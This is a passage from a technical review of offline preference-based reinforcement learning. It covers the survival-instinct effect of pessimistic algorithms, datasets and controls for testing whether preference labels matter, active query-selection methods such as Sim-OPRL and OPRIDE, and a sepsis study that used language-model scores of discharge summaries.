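T is the return with true rewards, and U and L are the highest and lowest of the other three returns. For the small maze, the degradation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 87%. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five datasets: the two mazes, traffic merging, the randomly moving robot and a kitchen task. They used these as the main tests of their method, OPRL. None of the five hopping-robot datasets had a degradation above 1.2%.

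Degradation can be low because the algorithm failed to use the true rewards, rather than because the data make rewards unnecessary. For the running robot, training on true rewards produced a score of only 468 with expert recordings, compared with 4,096 with medium recordings.

Imitation explains part of the effect. With zero rewards, advantage-weighted regression gives every recorded action the same weight, so the policy copies the data. A positive constant reward makes the method favour longer episodes. The hopping robot's episodes end when it falls, so this constant rewards staying upright. It led to higher returns than zero rewards did on all five hopping datasets.

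Given these results, OPRL's scores are good evidence that the policy learned something from the preference labels in the small maze, but not on the medium hopping dataset. On the same scale as before (0 for a random policy, 100 for the true rewards), OPRL scored 93.5 in the maze, where a policy trained with the average reward at every step would score only 12.8. On the hopping dataset, OPRL scored 93.6, and the average reward would score 103.6.

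### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that even negated rewards can produce a good policy. They trained policies on the medium hopping dataset with ATAC, a pessimistic offline algorithm. The policy trained with true rewards scored 84.8, where 100 is roughly expert performance. Policies trained with other rewards scored higher: 94.0 with zero rewards, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with negated rewards.

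The negated rewards penalise the robot for staying upright and for moving forward. Yet the robot trained on them stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for the policy trained on true rewards and 457 in the recordings. Imitation cannot explain this, because a policy that copied the recordings scored 53.3.

Li and colleagues' explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. They illustrate it with a grid world in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stop early if the agent touches lava and otherwise continue until time runs out. An agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The learner uses Jin and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm, which assigns a very low value wherever it has no data.

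This learner found the key with zero, random and negated rewards, and imitation failed. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the learner plans 20 steps ahead, recordings time out after 10 steps, and each step beyond the end of a recording counts as −2. The total values are then:

| Recorded trajectory | Missing steps | True rewards | Zero rewards | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches lava at step 4 | 16 | −33 | −32 | −31 |
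| Wanders until time runs out | 10 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Reaches the key and stays | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The key is the best choice in every column because the penalty for missing steps outweighs the rewards. Random rewards between 0 and 1 per step would not change the order. Imitation, in contrast, copies recorded actions regardless of where they lead, including actions that ended in lava a few steps later.

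### A hidden constraint

The general argument describes what a pessimistic algorithm does when someone gives it a wrong reward, r̃. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the dataset never contains action a in state s, and 0 if it does. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise the expected return under r̃, subject to an expected total of c no greater than 0

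Since c is never negative, the constraint allows only policies that stay within the recorded states and actions for the whole episode. The algorithm isn't given this constraint, but it has to do well under every reward function that agrees with r̃ on the recorded steps, and one of these functions subtracts a large penalty for each unrecorded step. Having to do well under that function has nearly the same effect as imposing the constraint. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

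Whether a policy that survives in this sense also performs well depends on the recordings. Li and colleagues say that a dataset has a positive bias if, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, every policy that solves the constrained problem is also close to the best policy under the true reward. Pessimistic learning succeeds if the rewards are correct or the data have this bias.

Positive bias can arise because failed episodes are shorter, as with the falling robot. It can also come from expert data, because a policy can stay within an expert's recordings only by behaving like the expert. But recorded behaviour isn't always good, and the medium hopping recordings themselves score only 44.3.

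### Where wrong rewards fail

The effect is much weaker on some datasets. These are further scores for ATAC:

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, early training | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Running robot, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Running robot, expert only | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

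The early-training recordings (called "medium-replay" in D4RL) come from many versions of a policy as it learned. They show many ways to stay upright, some much better than others, so the policy needs a reward to choose between them. Training with each of the three wrong rewards still beat imitation. The running robot's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate quality. When its recordings mix medium and expert behaviour, a policy can survive by copying either.

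The choice of algorithm matters too. Averaging Li and colleagues' scores over six hopping and walking datasets (medium, early training, and medium mixed with expert) gives:

| Algorithm | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 95 | 94 | 84 | 83 | 70 |
| PSPI | 98 | 95 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 79 | 33 | 51 | 45 | 48 |
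| Conservative Q-learning | 86 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 38 |
| Decision transformer | 80 | not tested | 75 | 78 | 77 |

Of the algorithms here, only ATAC and PSPI have a formal guarantee of pessimism. The rewards hardly affect the decision transformer, probably because it imitates recorded trajectories instead of maximising a return.

Before training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final step of every fall, since otherwise the policy could stay within the data by falling over. The second column shows the effect of this removal when the rewards were true. It made little difference for ATAC and PSPI, but it lowered implicit Q-learning's score from 79 to 33, below the 51 it scored with zero rewards. The gap between 79 and 51 therefore does not show how much implicit Q-learning depends on correct rewards. Preference experiments that keep the falls in the data need their own test with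 uninformative rewards.

The choice of settings also helped the wrong-reward policies slightly. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings per dataset and type of reward and kept the one with the best true score, which requires access to the true reward. The policies trained on true rewards had the same advantage, however, so this is unlikely to explain the main result.

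### What a score near the true reward proves

A policy's score is evidence of preference learning only to the extent that training on uninformative labels would have produced a lower score. Many claims that a method "matches the true reward" omit this comparison. A method built on a decision transformer, for instance, could nearly match the true reward on these six datasets even with meaningless labels. A small lead over another preference method may also come from staying closer to the recorded trajectories rather than from learning more from the labels.

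Beating the true reward on such data does not show that preferences were learned either, since ATAC's zero-reward policy did so by 9 points on the medium hopping dataset. The evidence is stronger when training on uninformative rewards fails. Choi and colleagues tested LiRE, their ranked-list method, on a simulated task where a robot arm reaches over a wall to press a button. LiRE succeeded 79% of the time with 500 answers from a scripted teacher, compared with 56% for training on the true reward and 2% for training on zero rewards. LiRE's labels must have contributed something, and the learned reward was apparently easier to optimise than the true one.

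Human labels can have this problem too. In the pen-turning experiments, scores were good even though the labels mostly contradicted the true reward.

### Datasets on which the reward matters

Choi and colleagues built new datasets rather than selecting from D4RL. For most of them, they recorded everything a simulated robot did while learning, until it succeeded about half the time. To check that the reward mattered, they trained implicit Q-learning with true, zero, random and negated rewards. On a box-closing task, the success rate was 93.4% with true rewards, 0.5% with zero rewards, and 0.1% with either random or negated rewards.

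Preference methods that had come close to the results of training with the true reward on D4RL did much worse on these datasets. The table gives average success rates over eight robot-arm tasks, with 500 answers for each preference method. The last column shows how much of the gap between training with zero rewards and training with true rewards each method closed.

| Training signal | Success rate | Share of gap closed |
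|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 86% | 100% |
| LiRE | 75% | 85% |
| OPRL | 43% | 43% |
| Preference Transformer | 41% | 40% |
| Plain reward model | 40% | 40% |
| Inverse preference learning | 24% | 18% |
| DPPO | 15% | 6% |
| Zero rewards | 10% | 0% |
| Random rewards | 9% | −1% |

Preference Transformer and inverse preference learning had both nearly matched the true rewards in Hejna and Sadigh's tests. The much larger gaps here suggest a weakness that the older datasets did not reveal.

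Some of the gap comes from how Choi and colleagues trained the methods. When they trained the plain reward model for 5,000 passes over the labels instead of 300, its average success rate rose from 40% to 57%. They also took the settings for DPPO and inverse preference learning from earlier work on other datasets. DPPO does not use implicit Q-learning, so a zero-reward run of implicit Q-learning isn't an exact baseline for DPPO.

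A reader cannot tell from a benchmark's name whether the reward matters. Li and colleagues also used a box-closing task from Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark on which Choi and colleagues' version is based. ATAC succeeded at this task 20% of the time with true rewards and 50% with zero rewards. The recordings came from a competent scripted policy, mostly with added noise, and ended when the arm succeeded. Li and colleagues note that without this early ending, every episode would last 500 steps and the data would generally have no positive bias.

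Later papers differ in their choice of data. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* used Choi and colleagues' datasets because constant or random rewards are not enough to learn those tasks. Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL mainly on low-quality exploratory recordings for a similar reason. But Xu and colleagues built the preference data for PRC from D4RL, and *LEASE* (2024) and *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used D4RL's walking, hopping and running robots and its simulated hand. The scores in these last three papers may reflect preference learning, but the choice of data makes that harder to establish.

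A dataset is a useful test if the offline algorithm used by the preference method scores high on it with the true rewards and low with uninformative ones. Poor recordings alone don't ensure this. If the algorithm cannot learn from them even with the true rewards, all preference methods will score badly for a reason unrelated to preferences.

### Controls for preference experiments

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely train with wrong rewards as well as the true ones. They also propose a score for a dataset's positive bias:

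estimated bias = J\* / (J\* − J_worst)

J\* is an estimate of the best possible return, and J_worst is the lowest return obtained with zero, random or negated rewards. If J_worst is at least J\*, the bias counts as infinite. With J\* taken as 100, ATAC's lowest score on the medium hopping dataset was 91.5, so the estimated bias is 100 / (100 − 91.5) = 11.8. For the running robot's early-training recordings, the lowest score was 31.1 and the estimate is only 1.5. J_worst depends on the algorithm, so a dataset's bias may need to be estimated again for each algorithm.

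Choi and colleagues' paper is the clearest example of such checks in preference learning. In *OPRIDE*, Yang and colleagues (not the group behind FB-PbRL) include "Survival Instinct" among the methods they compare. This is a useful control because OPRIDE uses only ten queries per task, so the recordings may account for much of the score.

Constant rewards are an imperfect control for a two-stage method because a fitted reward model never outputs the same number everywhere. A closer control would shuffle the preference labels among the pairs and leave everything else unchanged. The reward model would keep its architecture, its scale and its tendency to give similar states similar rewards, but would learn nothing about people's preferences. Shuffling also works for contrastive preference learning and DPPO, which have no separate reward to replace.

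Tests with noisy labels come close to this control if they reverse enough of the labels. Choi and colleagues' test stopped at 30% reversed, and labels carry no information only at 50%. If a method's score hardly changed between 0% and 50%, that would show the method was not using the labels, rather than that it was robust to noise.

### Why tolerance of wrong rewards can be useful

The survival instinct can help when the goal is a working policy. A reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons will contain errors, and a policy that stays within the range of recorded, competent behaviour has fewer ways to exploit those errors. If every recorded driver is safe and skilful, a mistaken reward may lead the policy to choose the wrong driving style, but it is unlikely to make it drive off the road.

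Li and colleagues tested this idea on 16 simulated tasks with safety limits. They deleted every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest, without giving it the costs. The policy stayed within the limit on nine tasks. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, which used the costs, did so on seven. But ATAC's policy usually earned less reward, and it far exceeded the limit on the tasks that involved moving in a circle. Each result comes from only three runs.

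Varied recordings may be the best data for testing a preference method but the hardest to use with few labels. They can support a better policy, but the learner needs an accurate reward to find it. With narrow recordings of good behaviour, a less accurate reward can be enough, but the policy has little room to improve or do anything new. Shin and colleagues could teach a robot to orbit a maze only because its random trips covered so many different movements.

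Bias in the data can also lead to behaviour the user does not want. If recordings end as soon as a task is complete and the learner treats the end as missing data, pessimism may favour slow attempts over quick ones. Li and colleagues warn that a policy can also learn social biases from its data, and that relabelling the same data with a different reward does not easily remove them. Preference labels have the same limit. People can reject a recorded habit in every comparison, but a sufficiently pessimistic policy will keep it if the recordings contain no alternative.

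## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Some learners can ask an expert for comparisons during training, and the choice of comparisons affects how many they need. OPRL asks the expert to compare recorded segments on which its reward models disagree, which should make the reward model more accurate wherever it is uncertain. The alternative is to ask only for comparisons that help identify the best policy.

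Yang and colleagues, who developed OPRIDE, illustrate the difference with four actions. Two end the episode with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. The other two earn exactly 0 but lead to a state with a high return, say 10. A learner designed to estimate the reward accurately would have the expert compare the first two actions, because only their rewards are uncertain. But the answer doesn't help it choose a policy, since those actions are worth at most 1 and the others are worth 10.

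The narrower aim makes the labels less reusable. If somebody later uses them for a robot that cannot reach the valuable state, the rewards of the first two actions will matter, but the learner never queried them.

### Sim-OPRL step by step

Sim-OPRL, the method by Pace and colleagues that asks about simulated trajectories, aims to find the best policy with few questions. The practical version works as follows:

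1. Train five transition models on different random samples of the recorded steps. Their average predicts what happens next, and the largest difference between any two of them measures the uncertainty.
2. Train five reward models on the labels collected so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy with the highest simulated return, after subtracting a penalty for uncertain transitions.
4. Simulate ten trajectories with each of these policies. Choose two trajectories, from different policies, for which the reward models' predicted preferences differ most.
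5. Ask the expert which is better, add the answer to the labels, and return to step 2 until the preference budget runs out.
6. Train the final policy in the simulated environment, with penalties for uncertain transitions and uncertain rewards.

For step 4, suppose one reward model gives two trajectories returns of 5 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 4. The predicted probabilities of preferring the first trajectory are 0.88 and 0.27, a difference of 0.61, so the expert's answer will be evidence for one reward model over the other. If the second model had given returns of 9 and 7, both probabilities would be 0.88 and the answer would not help to choose between the models.

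Sim-OPRL is optimistic about rewards. A policy becomes a candidate if it is best under any one of the reward models, even if it scores poorly under the others, because the expert can resolve the disagreement. Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about transitions, even when simulating trajectories to ask about, because uncertainty about transitions can't be resolved without trying the actions out. The final policy will avoid poorly understood situations anyway, so questions about them would waste the expert's time. On a small test problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed either the optimism or the pessimism from the simulations.

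### Why the reward-coverage term disappears

When the expert compares recorded trajectories, the reward term in Pace and colleagues' bound is proportional to

α × C_R / √(number of labels)

C_R is large if the recorded pairs contain little information about how the best policy compares with the reference. The factor α is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for uncertain ones, so the bound allows uncertain pairs to need fewer labels but doesn't guarantee it. Neither α nor C_R appears in the bound for Sim-OPRL. If C_R is 5, random recorded pairs need 25 times as many labels as Sim-OPRL to make the reward term equally small.

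The proof considers the policy the learner would choose if it knew the true reward but had only the learned transitions. As long as the true reward is among the plausible ones, this target policy is one of the candidates. Sim-OPRL asks about the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain, so no comparison between the target and another candidate can be more uncertain. The expert's answers reduce that uncertainty directly. If the learner can ask only about recorded pairs, it may be certain about all of them and still know little about the target.

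The proof assumes that the algorithm considers every plausible reward function. The practical version considers five, so it can miss the target policy.

Coverage still matters for the transitions. If errors in the transition model alone cause a shortfall of ε_T, the number of labels needed for a total shortfall of ε grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². For a target shortfall of 20 points, a transition model that causes a shortfall of 15 points requires four times as many labels as one that causes a shortfall of 10.

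### How many labels Sim-OPRL needs

Pace and colleagues counted the labels needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The figures are averages over six runs:

| Task | Random recorded pairs | Uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL | With access to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state test problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
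| Running robot, random recordings | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The last column is for an algorithm that runs its candidate policies in the true environment, so it can improve its transition model as well as its reward model.

Sim-OPRL needed the fewest labels of the three offline methods on every task. Its advantage over choosing uncertain pairs of recorded trajectories was largest on the five-state problem, where every recorded trajectory passes through the same bad state. The penalty for that state cancels out when two recorded trajectories are compared, but a simulated trajectory can avoid the state. On three other tasks, Sim-OPRL needed only 23% to 30% fewer labels. The method that used recorded pairs chose each one from just 45 candidates, so a wider search of the recordings might have narrowed the gap.

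The sepsis simulator, which Oberst and Sontag published in 2019, has 1,440 states based on heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, glucose and whether the patient has diabetes. At each of up to 20 steps, the policy chooses whether to give antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, and a patient dies when at least three vital signs are abnormal. The offline dataset held 10,000 episodes from a nearly optimal policy. Two patients who survive have the same return, so comparing them gives little information, which may be why this task took so many labels.

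A program labelled the trajectories in batches of 100 using the true reward, so a figure as low as 75 presumably involves interpolation. No clinician took part, but if one took two minutes per comparison, needing 225 labels instead of 642 would save almost 14 hours.

Sim-OPRL needed fewer labels when the recordings showed better behaviour. For the running robot, it needed 50 labels with random recordings, 36 with recordings of a mediocre policy, and 30 with recordings of both mediocre and expert behaviour. Perfect recordings were less useful on the five-state problem because they all showed the same sequence of actions.

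### OPRIDE: choosing recorded pairs by their value

Sim-OPRL differs from OPRL in both its aim and its use of simulated trajectories, so these results don't show which difference reduces the number of labels needed. OPRIDE provides a better test of the aim because its queries use only recorded segments.

OPRIDE trains two reward models and a value function for each. It then looks for the segments A and B with the largest

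| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |

If the first value function gives A and B values of 8 and 4, and the second gives them 5 and 7, the first puts A ahead by 4 and the second puts B ahead by 2. The result is |4 − (−2)| = 6. In the earlier example with four actions, the starting state is worth about 10 under both reward models, because its value assumes a good choice of action. The disagreement about the two poor actions therefore has almost no effect on the choice of question.

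The second part of OPRIDE, discount scheduling, guards against reward over-optimisation. In each training batch, the algorithm finds the 30% of steps whose Q-values differ most between the models and lowers their discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. A next state worth 10 then adds 7 to the Q-value instead of 9.9. The lower discount factor is pessimistic only if values are positive, since discounting a negative value more heavily raises the Q-value.

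With ten labels per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks and 56.8 on six mazes, while OPRL averaged 30.4 and 27.1. Information-directed reward learning, an earlier method that also tries to identify the best policy, averaged 57.0 and 52.8. Much of the improvement over OPRL therefore doesn't depend on OPRIDE's particular design.

Yang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. Averaged over the seven robot-arm tasks in this test, the scores were:

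| Choice of pairs | Discount | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 45.8 |
| Random | Scheduled | 58.1 |
| Disagreement about rewards | Scheduled | 56.8 |
| Difference in values | Scheduled | 83.5 |

Choosing pairs by value scored about 25 points higher than choosing them at random, while choosing by disagreement about rewards did no better than random. This result is the best evidence here for choosing comparisons to improve the policy, although two of the seven tasks account for about two-thirds of the gain over random pairs.

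A control with uninformative rewards weakens the comparison with OPRL. On a pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59.1 and OPRL 10.6, but training with zero rewards scored 57.5. A reward model fitted to ten labels can evidently be much worse than no reward, and OPRIDE may lead on this task only because it avoided that harm. On hammering and soccer, it beat the best uninformative reward by less than 5 points. The evidence that it learned from the labels is much stronger for sweeping (78.5 against 29.0) and pushing a coffee cup (59.4 against 7.6).

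Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people with gaming experience, each of whom made 50 comparisons per Atari game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five games. In Breakout, it scored 257, compared with 154 for information-directed reward learning and 126 for OPRL.

Restricting the questions to recorded pairs weakens the theoretical guarantee for OPRIDE's strategy. The main guarantee assumes that the learner can run the two policies it wants to compare. If it cannot, the bound gains a term that depends on how well the recordings cover the states the best policy visits. This term shrinks with more recordings but not with more labels.

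### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

Reward models often disagree about segments that are nearly equally good, which a person may be unable to compare. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a scripted teacher to measure how often this happens. The teacher skipped a question if the difference in return was too small, for example below 25 for 50-step segments with an average reward of 1 per step. On a task where a robot arm turns a dial, the teacher could answer 47% of the questions from a plain reward-model method that did not select its pairs, but only 32% of those from OPRL. On a hammering task, the figures were 50% and 13%.

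CLARIFY uses the skipped questions as information. It trains a network to turn each segment into a short vector, with two losses that shape the distances between vectors:

- The first moves two segments apart if the person could choose between them and closer together if the person could not.
- The second takes two answered questions at a time. It moves the two preferred segments towards each other, does the same with the two rejected ones, and separates the preferred from the rejected.

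The method then uses past answers to estimate how often people could choose between two segments a given distance apart. It mostly keeps new pairs at distances where clear answers were common, and from these it asks about the pairs on which the reward models disagree most.

This raised the share of answerable questions to 76% for the dial and 63% for the hammer. The resulting policies succeeded 58% of the time on average across seven robot-arm tasks, compared with 46% for OPRL and 87% for policies trained on the true reward. Mu and colleagues used datasets based on those of Choi and colleagues, where the reward matters. LiRE, the ranked-list method, succeeded only 37% of the time, but this test discarded close pairs, which LiRE normally learns from by treating them as ties.

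Clarity alone is a poor basis for choosing comparisons. When Mu and colleagues chose pairs only by how likely they were to be clear, success on the dial task fell from 78% to 61%, probably because the questions became too similar to one another.

In a test with human labels, a simulated walking robot reached a return of 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL after 100 questions. The labellers could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions, and 87% of those answers agreed with the true reward. For OPRL, the figures were 53% and 67%. The labellers were the researchers, who followed written criteria, and each method was run only three times. The gain in accuracy may matter more than the gain in answerable questions, since a wrong answer does more harm than a skipped question.

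A comparison can be informative even if it is easy for a person to answer. The reward models may disagree about it because their training data contained few similar segments. Expected information gain, which Shin and colleagues also tested, favours such pairs over ones that a person would find hard to judge.

### When the simulated trajectories are wrong

Sim-OPRL is not limited to comparing recorded trajectories, but an expert may have to judge simulated ones that could never happen. Its experiments cannot show how serious this problem is, because a scripted teacher can score an impossible recovery as easily as a realistic one. A clinician shown an impossible recovery might refuse to make the comparison, or might judge the patient by what would really have happened next.

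Labels on unrealistic trajectories can still be correct information about the reward. If a simulated patient recovers implausibly fast, for example, the clinician's preference for that outcome is still valid. But the final policy trains in the same simulation and may learn to rely on the impossible recovery. Sim-OPRL reduces this risk by penalizing uncertain transitions, which it identifies by disagreement among its five transition models, so a mistake that all five share goes unpenalized.

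*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people to correct the simulation. In one example, a simulated agent reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps to walk around it. People asked which agent did the task better may choose the first and so reinforce the error, but they will choose the second if asked which is more realistic.

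RENEW learns from such answers by replacing the return in the Bradley–Terry model with the log-probability that the transition model gives to the whole trajectory. Training then raises the model's probability for realistic transitions and lowers it for unrealistic ones. The questions start from states where the transition models disagree, because a policy is most likely to exploit an error there.

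In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number from randomly chosen starting states raised it to 93.2%. But comparisons are a very inefficient way to build a transition model from nothing. It took about a million labels to match what a model learned from 1,000 recorded transitions.

All these labels came from a program that knew the true transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect people to spot only obvious violations, such as walking through walls. Errors in a simulated patient's response to a drug may be much harder to see, and correcting them would take up some of the expert time that Sim-OPRL saves.

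### Waiting for the next question

If each question depends on the previous answers, the models must be updated while the expert waits. Because of this wait, Shin and colleagues had to run their study with people by selecting from labels collected in advance. Policy-focused methods have even more to update. OPRIDE trains its value functions for 10,000 steps before the first question and 100,000 before the tenth, and Sim-OPRL has to update a policy for every reward model.

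One solution is to ask several questions at a time, as Sim-OPRL did with its batches of 100 in the sepsis simulator. The expert then waits less often, but answers to earlier questions in a batch cannot be used to choose later ones. OPRIDE saves time by sharing all but the last layer among its reward models. A complete run took about an hour on one graphics processor, and using ten models instead of two added at most about 20 minutes.

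*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the computation needed for the update itself. Its method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a reward network briefly and identifies 200 directions in which the network's weights changed most. From then on, it adjusts only 200 numbers, one for each direction, and keeps a Gaussian distribution over their values. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates this distribution after each answer without revisiting earlier answers. The learner can then draw as many reward models from the distribution as it needs to choose the next question.

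With 60 labels on each of 12 datasets, PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and predicted held-out preferences at least as well. FB-PbRL could also update with little computation, because it fits only a short vector to the labels when the pretrained networks stay fixed. However, Yang and colleagues did not use it to choose comparisons.

It is less clear whether the better reward models led to better policies. Zhou and Biyik compared five methods, and the resulting policies all performed about equally well, and close to policies trained on the true reward. The datasets came from D4RL, where policies can do well even with wrong rewards, so the test may have been unable to reveal a difference.

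Zhou and Biyik also found that expected information gain was the only rule for choosing questions that did at least as well as random choice for all five of their methods. Random choice is also a strong baseline in language-model training, where *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares it with active selection at equal budgets. With crowdsourced labels, none of Zhou and Biyik's five methods predicted preferences well. They attribute this to differences between annotators, which a single Gaussian distribution over reward models cannot represent.

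## Preferences over patient records in intensive care

Researchers often motivate offline preference learning with intensive care but test it on simulated robots. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a treatment policy on preferences over 25,370 real intensive-care stays. The preferences came from a language model that scored the patients' discharge summaries, and no clinician compared two patients at any stage.

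### Why a reward for sepsis is hard to write

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Clinicians give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to keep blood flowing to the organs, but both can do harm. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) report in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that as many as two-thirds of patients develop fluid overload.

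The simplest reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. However, a stay in Tan and colleagues' data has up to 18 four-hour steps, each with a choice of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose, and this reward is a single number for the whole stay. It is also the same for a survivor who goes home in good health and one who needs dialysis for life.

Many researchers add rewards for improvement during treatment, often using the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems. But SOFA does not measure whether a patient will be able to live independently. Its circulation component also rises with the dose of vasopressors, so starting one can lower the reward even if the patient needs it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warn in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that short-term goals such as a target blood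 pressure may be only weakly related to survival.

The choice of reward affects the treatment a policy recommends. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for each drop in a patient's predicted risk of death, the average amount of fluid their policy recommended fell from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. *medR* (2026) automates part of the choice by generating candidate rewards and testing them on several measures. One measure is how well the total reward tracks a combination of mortality and worsening SOFA scores, and somebody still has to define that combination.

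Comparing two patients' whole courses of illness avoids the need for a reward formula, and can take account of how quickly each patient recovered, how much treatment they received and what lasting damage they suffered. Hospitals already record this information in discharge summaries.

### Turning discharge summaries into preferences

Tan and colleagues used records from a Boston hospital. They gave an open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-120B, the narrative parts of each patient's summary, along with the initial SOFA score, length of stay and dialysis status. Following written instructions, the model gave each stay one of these scores:

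| Score | Course of illness |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid or potentially modifiable deterioration |
| 2 | Died after a prolonged or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe unresolved complications, or close to death |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The difference between 1 and 2 on the scale resembles regret, since both patients died but the death rated 1 looked more avoidable. The difference between 3 and 5 is in the outcome. The scale therefore mixes two of the rules that people might use to compare trajectories.

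The model also rated how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stay dominated by an unrelated condition should get a low rating.

Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. If A is the preferred stay, the loss for the pair is

w × log(1 + exp(m − (R(A) − R(B))))

where w is the gap in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings, and the margin m grows with the gap. With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose A scores 5 and B scores 2, with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8. The weight is 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. If the margin is half the gap, or 1.5, and the reward model puts A ahead by 1, the loss is 2.10. Had B scored 4, the weight would be 0.72, the margin 0.5 and the loss only 0.34. Training therefore concentrates on pairs with very different outcomes. A further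 penalty on squared rewards keeps them small.

The reward model assigns a number to each four-hour step from 48 clinical variables and the doses given. Tan and colleagues clipped extreme values and squeezed the rest into the range from −1 to 1. This preserves the ranking of single steps by reward but can change the ranking of whole stays by total reward. For example, a two-step stay with raw rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than one with 1.4 and 1.4 (3 versus 2.8), but after squeezing with a hyperbolic tangent the totals are about 1.0 and 1.8. Tan and colleagues then trained the policy on the squeezed rewards with conservative Q-learning.

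The labels and the trajectories also cover different periods. Each trajectory runs from at most 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to 48 hours after it, while the score reflects the whole hospital stay. If a patient recovers from sepsis and has a stroke two weeks later, training may lead the reward model to link the low score to events in the first three days. The relevance rating reduces this problem only if the language model detects this mismatch.

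### How well the scores match clinicians' judgments

Three clinicians on the research team scored 150 of the summaries using the same scale. Their agreement with the language model was almost as close as their agreement with one another:

| Measure | Between clinicians | Clinician and language model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Same score | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Within one point | 99.8% | 98.9% |
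| Weighted kappa for relevance | 0.684 | 0.661 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In this version, a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

The language model applied the scale about as consistently as a clinician would. But high agreement is easier on this scale because scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, and the summary normally shows who died. The finer distinctions are harder, and two clinicians gave different scores to about one summary in four. The test also doesn't show that clinicians would have chosen this scale, or that they would rank two patients the same way when comparing them side by side.

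### What the learned reward tracks

Tan and colleagues checked the learned reward by correlating each patient's total reward with several outcomes. Support-free days are days in the first week when the patient was alive without vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. The discharge score ranges from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home. NEWS2 is a warning score based on vital signs.

| Reward | Support-free days | Time to shock resolution | Death | Vasopressor dose | Discharge score |
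|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Learned from shuffled scores | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The learned reward had the strongest correlation with every outcome except death, which the survival and SOFA rewards include directly. About 15% of the patients died, so a reward that ranked every survivor above every patient who died, without ties, would have a correlation of −0.62 with death. A correlation of −0.57 is close to that.

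The correlation of 0.59 with the discharge score is less impressive, because the language model's input included where patients went after discharge and instructions for interpreting it. The reward model did not receive this information, but it was trained on scores that partly reflected it.

As a control, Tan and colleagues randomly reassigned the scores among patients and fitted the reward again, and almost all of the correlation disappeared. The original scores therefore contained information about patients' outcomes. However, Tan and colleagues don't report a policy trained on the reward fitted to the shuffled scores, so the control doesn't show how much of the policy's apparent success came from the preferences.

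### Estimating a policy's effect without using it

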